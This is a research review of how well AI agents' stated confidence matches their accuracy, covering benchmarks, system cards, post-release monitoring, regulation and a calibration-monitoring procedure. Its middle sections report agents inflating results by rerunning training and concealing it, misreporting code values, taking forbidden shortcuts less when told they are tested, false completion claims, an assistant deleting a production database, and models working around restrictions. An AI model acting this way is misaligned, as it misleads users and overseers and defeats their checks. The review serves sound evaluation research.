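The June 2026 benchmark by Kumar and colleagues tests step confidence on a simple task, in which a model is told what to click on a screenshot and either hits or misses the target. The four datasets are ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision. The open-weight models are two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two models built to operate computers, UI-TARS-1.5 and POINTS-GUI-G.

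Eight of the methods also work on hosted models. Three of them compare repeated samples (self-consistency, semantic entropy and lexical similarity). Two use the model's stated confidence, one in a single stage and the other in two. HEDGE rewords the instruction, ImgHEDGE alters the image, and CCP is a hybrid method. The table gives the highest AUROC that any of the eight reached for each hosted model and dataset.

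| Dataset | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.798 (CCP) | 0.648 (stated) | 0.966 (stated) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.735 (CCP) | 0.731 (CCP) | 0.856 (stated) |
| OSWorld-G | 0.770 (stated) | 0.616 (CCP) | 0.880 (stated) |
| UI-Vision | 0.723 (stated) | 0.651 (CCP) | 0.791 (CCP) |

CCP and stated confidence each came first in six of the twelve combinations, but neither was reliable in all of them. On OSWorld-G, Claude's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.478 in one version and 0.549 in the other, about the same as guessing. Gemini's AUROC of 0.966 may be high because many of its misses were far from the target and easy to detect. Gemini hit the target on only 45% of ScreenSpot-V2 items, while the smaller Qwen model hit it on 88%.

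On open-weight models, methods that read the network's internal activity did best in 13 of 16 combinations. Even there, identifying a doubtful click did not reveal where the target was. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a circle of fixed size around the click needed a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels to contain the target's center 90% of the time, which is large enough to cover much of an ordinary screen.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

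In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software problems that typically require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after it ended. The estimating agents could read the code but not the test results. In another version, the researchers told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

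| Model (success rate) | ECE: before | After | After bug hunt | AUROC: before | After | After bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

An ordinary review made GPT-5.2-Codex worse calibrated and Gemini somewhat better, and left Claude about the same. In all three models, it separated good patches from bad ones slightly less well than the forecasts had. With 100 tasks, none of those differences is statistically significant, but seeing the finished patch gave no visible advantage. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the patch failed.

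The bug hunt gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for every model, at about twice the cost of an ordinary review. One failed patch added a single line meant to make a library catalog return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being right, while the bug hunter gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would still drop the identifier.

However, the bug hunt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence almost equally on good and bad patches. A simple correction fitted to the results reduced the ordinary review's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more on the bad patches, which suggests that the search found real problems, though the sample is too small to be sure. All of these estimates were still poor. The best Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Stating each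 model's average success rate for every task would have scored better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 respectively.

Predictions were also unreliable when the models agreed. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Claude's confidence fell as it worked, but its estimates became no more informative about whether it would succeed. Its average estimate dropped from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The drop was slightly larger on the tasks Claude went on to solve. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in earlier Claude models. They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, an easier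 set of 500 tasks, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the first step.

The difference may come from who gives the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the run so far, using a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion.

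### When looking back helps

Reviewing helped more in the household simulator. Yang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 tasks each. Each model listed the requirements it expected to meet before starting a task, and those it believed it had met afterwards. Both times, it gave the probability that its list was exactly right, so the second probability measures report confidence. The simulator sometimes interfered without telling the agent, for example by making it drop a mop.

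All eight models had a lower ECE after the work than before it, with the average falling from 0.36 to 0.22. AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.78 to 0.80. The models remained overconfident and still tended to list requirements they had not met. Larger models were not always better. GPT-6.1 Terra had a lower ECE than GPT-6.1 Sol both before and after the work.

These agents could see whether the lights were on or the bread was still on the floor. The code reviewers had no test results and had to work out what the patch would do. That difference probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies, and suggests that an agent should run a test or inspect the result before stating its confidence. The studies also measure different events, though, since a model can correctly judge that it failed.

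### Epoch AI's research test

No test suite settles whether a research project succeeded. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues attributed the low scores partly to the agents' poor judgment of what is publishable.

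In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

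Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, and because scores vary by chance, this let a useless method look good. If an agent runs such a method ten times and reports only the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly, and only for some measures, and Sol didn't mention them. Both also presented existing ideas as new.

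An ordinary calibration test could miss much of this. Owen and Bye note that the descriptions of the methods were not directly untrue, but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A grader who checked each sentence might mark most of them correct. A test of the confidence a report conveys therefore has to assess the whole report, for example by asking whether a reader would correctly estimate the gain.

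### Overconfidence or knowing misstatement?

Some developers now count false claims of completion in their tests. Such a claim could be honest overconfidence, where the agent accurately reports its own assessment but that assessment is too favorable. It could also be a knowing misstatement, where the agent contradicts information it had already taken into account.

The most direct evidence is what the agent wrote while working. Epoch AI's transcripts show that both models recognized that the repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which is hard to reconcile with honest overconfidence. Owen and Bye still say it is unclear how far the behavior reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. A transcript without such a passage would prove less, because a model may not write down everything that influences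 its report.

Comparing an agent's report with its work can show that a claim is false, but not why the agent made it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post, describes solutions in which Claude Fable 5.2 claimed to use numbers slightly different from those in its code, but different enough to change what the solution did. An agent could make such errors by accident, but accidental errors should sometimes make the work look worse, so a long series that all make it look better would suggest another cause. Evaluators could also ask the agent for the probability that each claim is true before it writes its report. If it gives 20% and then reports success without qualification, ignorance doesn't explain the false claim.

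Another test is to change what the agent believes about its situation. peralice added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 had taken the shortcut because it misunderstood the rules, the line should have made little difference, unless it also hinted at what the rules were. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in one project, Fable gamed an image-recognition task "both knowingly and unknowingly".

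Graded examples can correct an agent's honest overconfidence as long as new tasks resemble the old ones. But if the agent behaves better when it expects to be tested, the graded examples show its best behavior, and the corrected confidence will be too high in ordinary use.

### When an agent should pause and ask

Suppose success is worth V, failure costs L, and asking a person costs k, after which the task succeeds. With a probability p of being right, acting is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average and asking is worth V − k. The agent should act on its own only if

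p > 1 − k / (V + L).

If asking costs $5, success is worth $20 and a mistake costs $30 to fix, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 90%. If the action would permanently delete data worth $50,000, the threshold is 99.99%. Taking a backup first, so that a mistake costs $230, lowers it to 98%. Irreversibility matters because long tasks are feasible only when agents can recover from mistakes.

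The relevant p is the probability that the action is the right one to take, given everything the agent did before it. An agent may be 99% sure that a delete command will run correctly, but if nineteen earlier steps were each 99% reliable and independent, the chance that the command is the right one to run is only 83%.

Agents that overestimate their chance of success pause too rarely. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in sequence. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so accepting made sense only when the chance of success was above 50%. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Seeing the results of earlier contracts helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits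 rose even though it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost no profit.

Stated confidence is of little use at a threshold of 99.99%, even from a careful model. An evaluator would need to see about 30,000 error-free actions at that stated confidence to justify the figure. A fixed rule that a person must approve the action is more practical, and the surrounding software should enforce it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper leaves the severity of such failures out of its overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

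For less drastic decisions, the quality of an agent's confidence estimates determines how often people have to step in. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a policy decided which verdicts to send to a clinician. Alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

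Both shares are surprisingly large. If reviewers corrected every error they saw, checking a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would be enough to reach 76% on average. The framework also requires statistical evidence from separate cases that the target has been met, and it allows for imperfect reviewers. These two features may explain much of the gap. Even so, choosing between two almost equally accurate agents would change the number of audits that clinicians have to read by 96 per thousand.

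## What do developers report, and do they track calibration after release?

A hospital deciding which of an agent's verdicts to send to a clinician needs to know how far it can trust the agent's confidence. Developers report their tests of a model at release in a system card. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI report errors, and Anthropic's also covers abstentions, but their main tests of factual accuracy don't compare confidence with accuracy. Both companies monitor their models after release, mostly for misuse and misbehavior. No leading provider appears to have published a calibration figure from live use, and the main laws and standards don't require one.

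### What the newest cards contain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model, which share the same weights. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted users. The card's honesty section has four tests, none of which measures calibration.

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one test, which uses cases users had flagged. OpenAI lists the same test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from early October, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

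It is unclear whether the cards from November include a calibration result, and the same question is open for Gemini 4. The Fable 5.2 card does have a section on honesty, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception".

For the other developers, the table relies on older documents, and those for their current models may be more complete. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) gave accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA. xAI's announcement of Grok 4.1 the same month gave a hallucination rate for a sample of real user questions. Meta's model card for Llama 4 (April 2025) and DeepSeek's report on R1 (January 2025) gave accuracy on standard benchmarks.

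| Model | Accuracy or errors | Abstentions | Stated confidence or calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | Yes | Yes | None in the honesty section |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Accuracy | Unconfirmed | A comment by testers; otherwise unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Errors in flagged cases | Unconfirmed | None in the hallucination section |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Errors in flagged cases | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
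| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Accuracy | None known | None known |
| Grok 4.1 | Errors | None known | None known |
| Llama 4 | Accuracy | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy | None known | None known |

Accuracy alone is the least informative of these results because it doesn't distinguish refusals from errors. For example, R1 scored lower than the older DeepSeek-V3 on a Chinese version of SimpleQA, which DeepSeek attributed mainly to R1 refusing some questions after safety training.

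Some developers may already have calibration data that they don't publish. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists the model's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam as 74.2% with tools, but gives no calibration error. If Anthropic used the exam's standard prompt, which asks the model to state its confidence in each answer, it could calculate the calibration error from the answers it has already collected.

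### Anthropic's tests of honesty

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones, as a share of all questions) was 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. As in Artificial Analysis's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the extra answers must have been right only about half the time.

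A model can get a net score of 0.57 by answering 57% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering every question and getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Anthropic therefore also charts the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but the chart doesn't include confidence figures.

The score is also much higher than the one from Artificial Analysis, which gave Fable 5.1 about 43 out of 100 on the full benchmark. The public part has 600 questions, so chance could move the score by at most about seven points, half the difference. The public questions may be easier than the rest. They had also been public for months before the model's training cutoff in June 2026, so the model may have seen some of the answers.

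A further reason is that the safeguards on Fable 5.1, which most customers use, can pass questions about cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and questions about biology to Opus 5, both older models. Anthropic ran all its honesty tests on Mythos 5.1, and a calibration figure for that model alone would not fully describe the service those customers receive.

Anthropic also measures false completion claims, which it defines as "claiming a task is complete, successful, or verified when it is not". It does this in an automated audit, where two other models each put the tested model through about 2,100 scenarios. The audit averages scores for this and dozens of other behaviors over the roughly 4,100 investigations. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false completion claims than previous Claude models and was much less likely to misrepresent the contents of files or earlier messages.

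That is useful to know, but an agent can make fewer false claims without becoming a better judge of its own work. Suppose an agent reports success on all of 100 tasks but completes only 70, so 30 of its claims are false. If a new version completes 85 and still reports success every time, only 15 are false. The rate has halved, but a report of success still doesn't help a user find the failures. To show whether an agent had improved at the tasks or at judging its own work, Anthropic would need to publish how often it reported failure and how often those reports were correct.

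In MASK, another of the honesty tests, the tester finds out what a model believes, then pressures it to contradict those beliefs. On 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. For example, it was more willing to follow instructions to write that the moon landing was faked, even though it recognized in its reasoning that the claim was false.

MASK tests whether a model's statements match its beliefs. It does not measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model with many false beliefs could state them all with 99% confidence and still get a perfect score on MASK.

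Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview lists calibration among the properties that make up honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card. The summary defines calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The second half of this definition describes abstention, which may be why a test that counts abstentions can seem to cover both halves.

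The set of tests also changes from card to card. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had separate tests for factual questions in several languages and for questions with false premises. Neither has its own heading in the Fable 5.1 card. So even a developer that reports a lot about honesty may not give outsiders results they can track from one model to the next.

The only known comment on calibration in the Fable 5.2 card concerns scientific judgment. Anthropic had teams of experts work with Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology and chemistry problems. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic concludes that the model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This fits the results of Epoch AI's research test, in which agents presented existing ideas as new. But the conclusion is based on people's reading of the model's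 work, not on stated probabilities or a count of how often the model was right.

### OpenAI's test on flagged conversations

OpenAI's hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra uses cases that users had flagged, so its questions come from real use. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience instead consist of short questions with exact answers, and a model could do well on them but still make mistakes in the longer, messier conversations people have with chatbots.

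However, the error rate on flagged cases is far higher than in ordinary traffic, because users flag conversations when something seems to have gone wrong. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on the card's safety benchmarks, which it also builds from difficult conversations, are "not representative of average production traffic".

Flagged cases are even less suitable for measuring calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 900 are right and 100 wrong. Users flag 20 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, two of the right ones. The model's confidence in the 22 flagged answers is still 90%, but only 9% of them are right. The expected calibration error computed from these answers would be 0.81, although the model's true error is zero.

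Selecting conversations that users flagged can also make a new model look better than it is. If the old model answers a question wrong half the time, users will flag only the conversations in which it was wrong. Asked the same question again, the old model would answer correctly half the time. A fair comparison therefore has to run both models again on the flagged questions.

Finally, users can flag only the errors they notice. They may miss a wrong date in a biography because the model stated it confidently. If a new model makes fewer obvious mistakes but more plausible ones, the test could show improvement even though users are misled more often.

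OpenAI also publishes results from a separate internal hallucination benchmark, which have drawn criticism. Fortune quotes Stanford University researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy as saying that the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests. In a note on the launch post, OpenAI describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning it tried several reasoning settings and reported the best result. If the best accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate came from different settings, no user could get both at once.

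### From calibration plots to error rates

OpenAI has published more about calibration in the past. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 plotted confidence against accuracy before and after post-training. The 2024 paper that introduced SimpleQA included two such plots for chat and reasoning models. One measured confidence by what the models stated, and the other by how often they gave the same answer when asked the same question 100 times. Larger models were better calibrated on both measures, but all overstated their confidence.

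Later system cards focused on errors. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, gave accuracy and hallucination rates on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI said o4-mini did worse than o1 and o3 on PersonQA because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, separated wrong answers from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues use its SimpleQA results to show why this matters.

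| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers because it almost never declined to answer. The flagged-case test in the GPT-6 cards reflects real use more closely than these figures do, but it doesn't allow this kind of comparison unless OpenAI also reports how often each model declined.

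OpenAI hasn't explained why it stopped including calibration plots in its system cards. One likely reason is that the GPT-4 method no longer suits its main models. That method relied on the probability of a single answer letter, which means little when a model reasons before answering. The two methods in the SimpleQA paper avoid this problem because they need only the text of the answers, so they would work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

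### What providers monitor after release

A system card mostly records tests run before release. In the Astra card, OpenAI says its figures for older models may differ from those it published at launch, because they may come from later versions of those models. So a model can change after its card comes out, and OpenAI retests some older models when it releases a new one. A calibration figure from launch could therefore go out of date.

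Most of the monitoring that providers have documented for deployed models is meant to detect dangerous behavior. OpenAI monitors for misalignment whenever Astra uses tools for an outside customer, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". It also tracks categories of unsafe content after launch. Anthropic keeps Fable users' conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although some business customers can opt out of this storage. When it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked.

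These systems would probably miss most ordinary overconfidence. A misalignment monitor checks for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't, such as evading a restriction or deceiving a user. An honest mistake stated with 99% confidence may show no such sign in either the answer or the reasoning. OpenAI's new monitoring of external use also covers only work with tools, so it excludes questions that Astra answers from memory.

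OpenAI has come closest to measuring a model's behavior on representative traffic. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply, and labeled the results automatically. OpenAI estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 replies. It used the same method to estimate how often the model would deceive users.

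This sample resembles what users really ask, unlike a set of flagged cases. OpenAI warns that the estimates apply to one point in time, because both the traffic and its own methods change. In earlier research, it could predict whether true rates would rise very significantly, so it must have compared some of its predictions with what happened after release. For the Astra card, it ran a similar simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

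A sample like this could also support a calibration test, but the pilot did not record a confidence level for each reply or whether the reply's claims were true. Harassment is easier to label automatically than the truth of a claim about tax law or a patient's medication, because a grader can usually recognize harassment from the conversation alone. xAI tested Grok 4.1 for factual errors on a sample of real questions and reported a rate of 4.2%, but did not compare those errors with the model's confidence.

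Some companies also disclose individual incidents. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI described six cases of its models hiding mistakes or making up data, and set out how it will disclose such cases in future. Reports like these help outsiders understand how a model can mislead users. But readers can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many conversations the six cases came from, and a list of failures leaves out the times a model was confident and right.

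It is therefore unknown whether any provider tracks calibration after release. None of the practices above amounts to tracking it, and none of the leading providers appears to have announced that it does, though they could be doing so privately. OpenAI and Anthropic both have researchers who have studied calibration, and both can see the token probabilities that they withhold from customers. They also receive complaints and ratings from users, and could have graders check a small sample of answers every week.

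There are also reasons to doubt that developers regularly track calibration after release. Checking facts is expensive, and a model's confidence has no single definition when most users never ask for a number. A provider that found its model was well calibrated would also have a commercial reason to publish the result. The absence of such announcements is weak evidence that the results are missing or unfavorable, though companies also keep many favorable measurements private.

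### What laws and standards ask for

No major legal or voluntary framework explicitly requires language model developers to publish their models' calibration. Several cover accuracy or monitoring, but they apply to different companies.

| Framework | On accuracy and uncertainty | After release | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Provider must declare accuracy and the metrics used | Provider must collect and analyze performance data | Companies that provide AI systems for listed uses, such as hiring |
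| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Provider must document tests and their results | Serious incidents, for the most capable models | Companies that offer such models in the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | Covers hallucination where it contributes to a severe risk | Monitoring for severe risks | Companies that sign it |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | No general accuracy duty; covers catastrophic risk | Critical safety incidents | Developers of the largest models |
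| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Evidence that a system is valid and reliable | Monitoring in production | Nobody |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Scores what companies disclose | Includes disclosure about use and impact | Nobody |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover areas such as hiring, credit scoring and exam grading, come closest to what a user would need. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, keep performance consistent throughout the system's life, and keep collecting performance data after the sale. The Act doesn't specify a metric, so a provider could report a calibration error but doesn't have to. The Act also requires information that helps users interpret the output. If a hiring tool displays "85% confident" beside each applicant, that information arguably includes how often such assessments are right.

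These duties apply to the company that sells the hiring tool, which often did not develop the language model inside it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses like hiring until as late as December 2027.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, have had separate duties. They must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. For the most capable models, the documentation must include detailed evaluation results, and developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but developers don't have to publish it, so a calibration result could be documented without any user seeing it.

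The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with these duties. It concentrates on four severe risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists a tendency to hallucinate and a lack of reliable performance among the model properties that may contribute to these risks, and it calls for monitoring after release. But a developer could satisfy it without measuring calibration on everyday questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, which doesn't exempt it from the Act.

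Anthropic cites California's law and the EU code as reasons for its compliance framework. California's law requires developers of the largest models to publish reports when they release a model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. It was written to address catastrophes, so it would not normally cover a chatbot that is wrong in a fifth of the answers it marks as certain.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers broader but voluntary guidance. In its 2023 framework, NIST asks organizations to show that a system is valid and reliable, to monitor it in production, and to report the uncertainty of their measurements. This uncertainty is the margin of error of a test result, such as an accuracy of 80% plus or minus three points, and not the calibration of the confidence a model attaches to each answer. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI is more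 relevant to calibration because it lists "confabulation", described as confidently stated but false content, among the main risks of the technology.

Public pressure hasn't led developers to disclose more either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and the researchers found companies especially secretive about how people use their models after release and with what effects.

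A company that builds a hiring tool on a hosted model may therefore have a duty to monitor the tool's accuracy, while the model's developer has no duty to publish how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the tool uses that confidence to decide which applications a person should read, the company will have to test how well it matches accuracy on the company's own cases, and again when the developer changes the model.

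## What would it take to monitor a deployed model's calibration?

A company can check whether a hosted model's confidence matches its accuracy by periodically grading a random sample of recent answers. For example, an insurer whose assistant tells customers whether their policy covers a loss might check whether about 90% of the answers marked 90% confident are right, and whether that is still true a month later. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but it is harder to find out which answers were right and which model gave them.

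### The procedure

1. Define the event that the confidence refers to. For the insurer, it could be that the claims department later reaches the same decision. In the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues, an agent may have to decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the right baseline reading, use the right time window and cite evidence from the record. The evaluator must decide in advance whether a correct verdict reached by a shortcut counts as a success.
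2. Record a confidence for each answer before anyone knows the outcome, along with the date, the task, the prompt and the model version. Few users ask for a number, so the software can ask for one in a separate call after the answer, which leaves the answer itself unchanged.
3. Draw a random sample of real traffic, separately at each confidence level so that rare levels are not left with too few answers.
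4. Find out which of the sampled answers were right. Graders shouldn't see the confidence, because it could sway them.
5. Compare confidence with accuracy for each task and confidence level. An assistant that is ten points overconfident about water damage and ten points underconfident about theft could look perfect on average.
6. Repeat the measurement on new answers and look for changes.
7. Act on the result, for example by correcting the confidence figures, sending more answers to staff or going back to an earlier model. Chatrath and colleagues choose a rule for human review on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on cases that played no part in the choice. This guards against a rule that works well only on the cases used to choose it.

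| Step | Provider | Business customer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the event | For broad types of task | For its own task | For its own questions |
| Record confidence | By any method, including internal activity | From text, or log-probabilities if available | Same as the customer |
| Sample real traffic | Yes, within its privacy terms | Its own traffic only | Only if someone grants access |
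| Obtain labels | Expensive, as it rarely learns outcomes | Often from its own records | Yes, for questions it writes |
| Estimate the gap | Yes | Yes, at common confidence levels | Yes, on its own questions |
| Watch for drift | Yes, and it knows what it changed | Yes, but it may not learn the cause | By repeating fixed questions |
| Act | Retrain, correct or delay an update | Change the threshold or the model | Publish the results |

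The provider has the best access to the model, but the customer usually has better labels. For example, an insurer will eventually learn whether each claim was covered, while the provider may never find out. An auditor has less access than either, but can compare several companies' models on the same questions.

### How many answers to grade

If a fraction p of the answers in a group are right, the number needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus d is about

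n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For p = 0.9 and d = 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138.3, so the insurer needs 139 graded answers. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two points raises the number to 865. Answers at lower confidence need larger samples because their outcomes vary more.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Answers for ±5 points | Answers for ±2 points | Average apparent gap with 100 answers |
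|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 865 | 2.4 points |
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 3.2 points |
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 4.0 points |

For four types of claim and these three confidence levels, the insurer would need 3,080 graded answers to get within five points for every combination. Sampling by confidence level keeps the total down. If only 2% of answers had a confidence of 80%, a simple random sample would need about 12,300 answers to include 246 of them.

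The last column of the table shows why expected calibration error (ECE) is biased upward in small samples. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 90% and the insurer grades 100 answers. By chance, it might find 87 or 92 right, and either result adds to ECE. The average absolute gap is about

√(2p(1 − p) / (πn)) = √(0.18 / 314) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. If every group is like this one, the expected ECE is also 2.4 points.

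Splitting the data into smaller groups increases the bias. A thousand answers at 90% confidence have an average gap of 2.4 points when split into ten groups of 100, but nearly 5 points when split into 40 groups of 25. An insurer that cut its monthly sample from 100 answers per group to 25 would see ECE roughly double even if the model hadn't changed.

The insurer can simulate a perfectly calibrated model to check whether its measured ECE is higher than chance would normally produce. A computer marks each graded answer "right" with a probability equal to its recorded confidence, calculates ECE for the whole sample, and repeats this a thousand times. The insurer then compares its measured ECE with the simulated values. Subtracting 2.4 points from every result instead would be wrong, because the bias shrinks when the model is miscalibrated. If answers marked 90% are right 85% of the time, the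 average measured gap with 100 answers is about 5.3 points, only slightly more than the true 5.

### Telling drift from chance

Suppose the accuracy of answers marked 90% falls to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer needs about 316 graded answers if it compares their accuracy with the stated 90%. If it compares their accuracy with last month's measured accuracy instead, it needs about 686 graded answers from each month, because last month's figure is also uncertain.

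False alarms add up when an evaluator checks many groups. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, there will be about one false alarm a week even when the model is perfectly calibrated for every group. Before acting, the insurer could require stronger evidence or a second sample that confirms the first.

A running total uses small weekly samples more efficiently. For each graded answer, the insurer adds the model's confidence and subtracts 1 if the answer was right. With 50 answers a week at 90% confidence, a calibrated model's total stays near zero, with a standard deviation of 4.2 after four weeks. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, the total rises by about 5 a week and reaches about 20 after four weeks, which a calibrated model would be very unlikely to reach by chance.

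To find the cause, the insurer can also ask a fixed set of questions every day. If the answers get worse, the service has probably changed. If they stay the same while accuracy on live traffic falls, customers are probably asking harder questions. The insurer needs to check the fixed set regularly, because the right answers can change, for example when a new law takes effect.

### Late, missing and wrong labels

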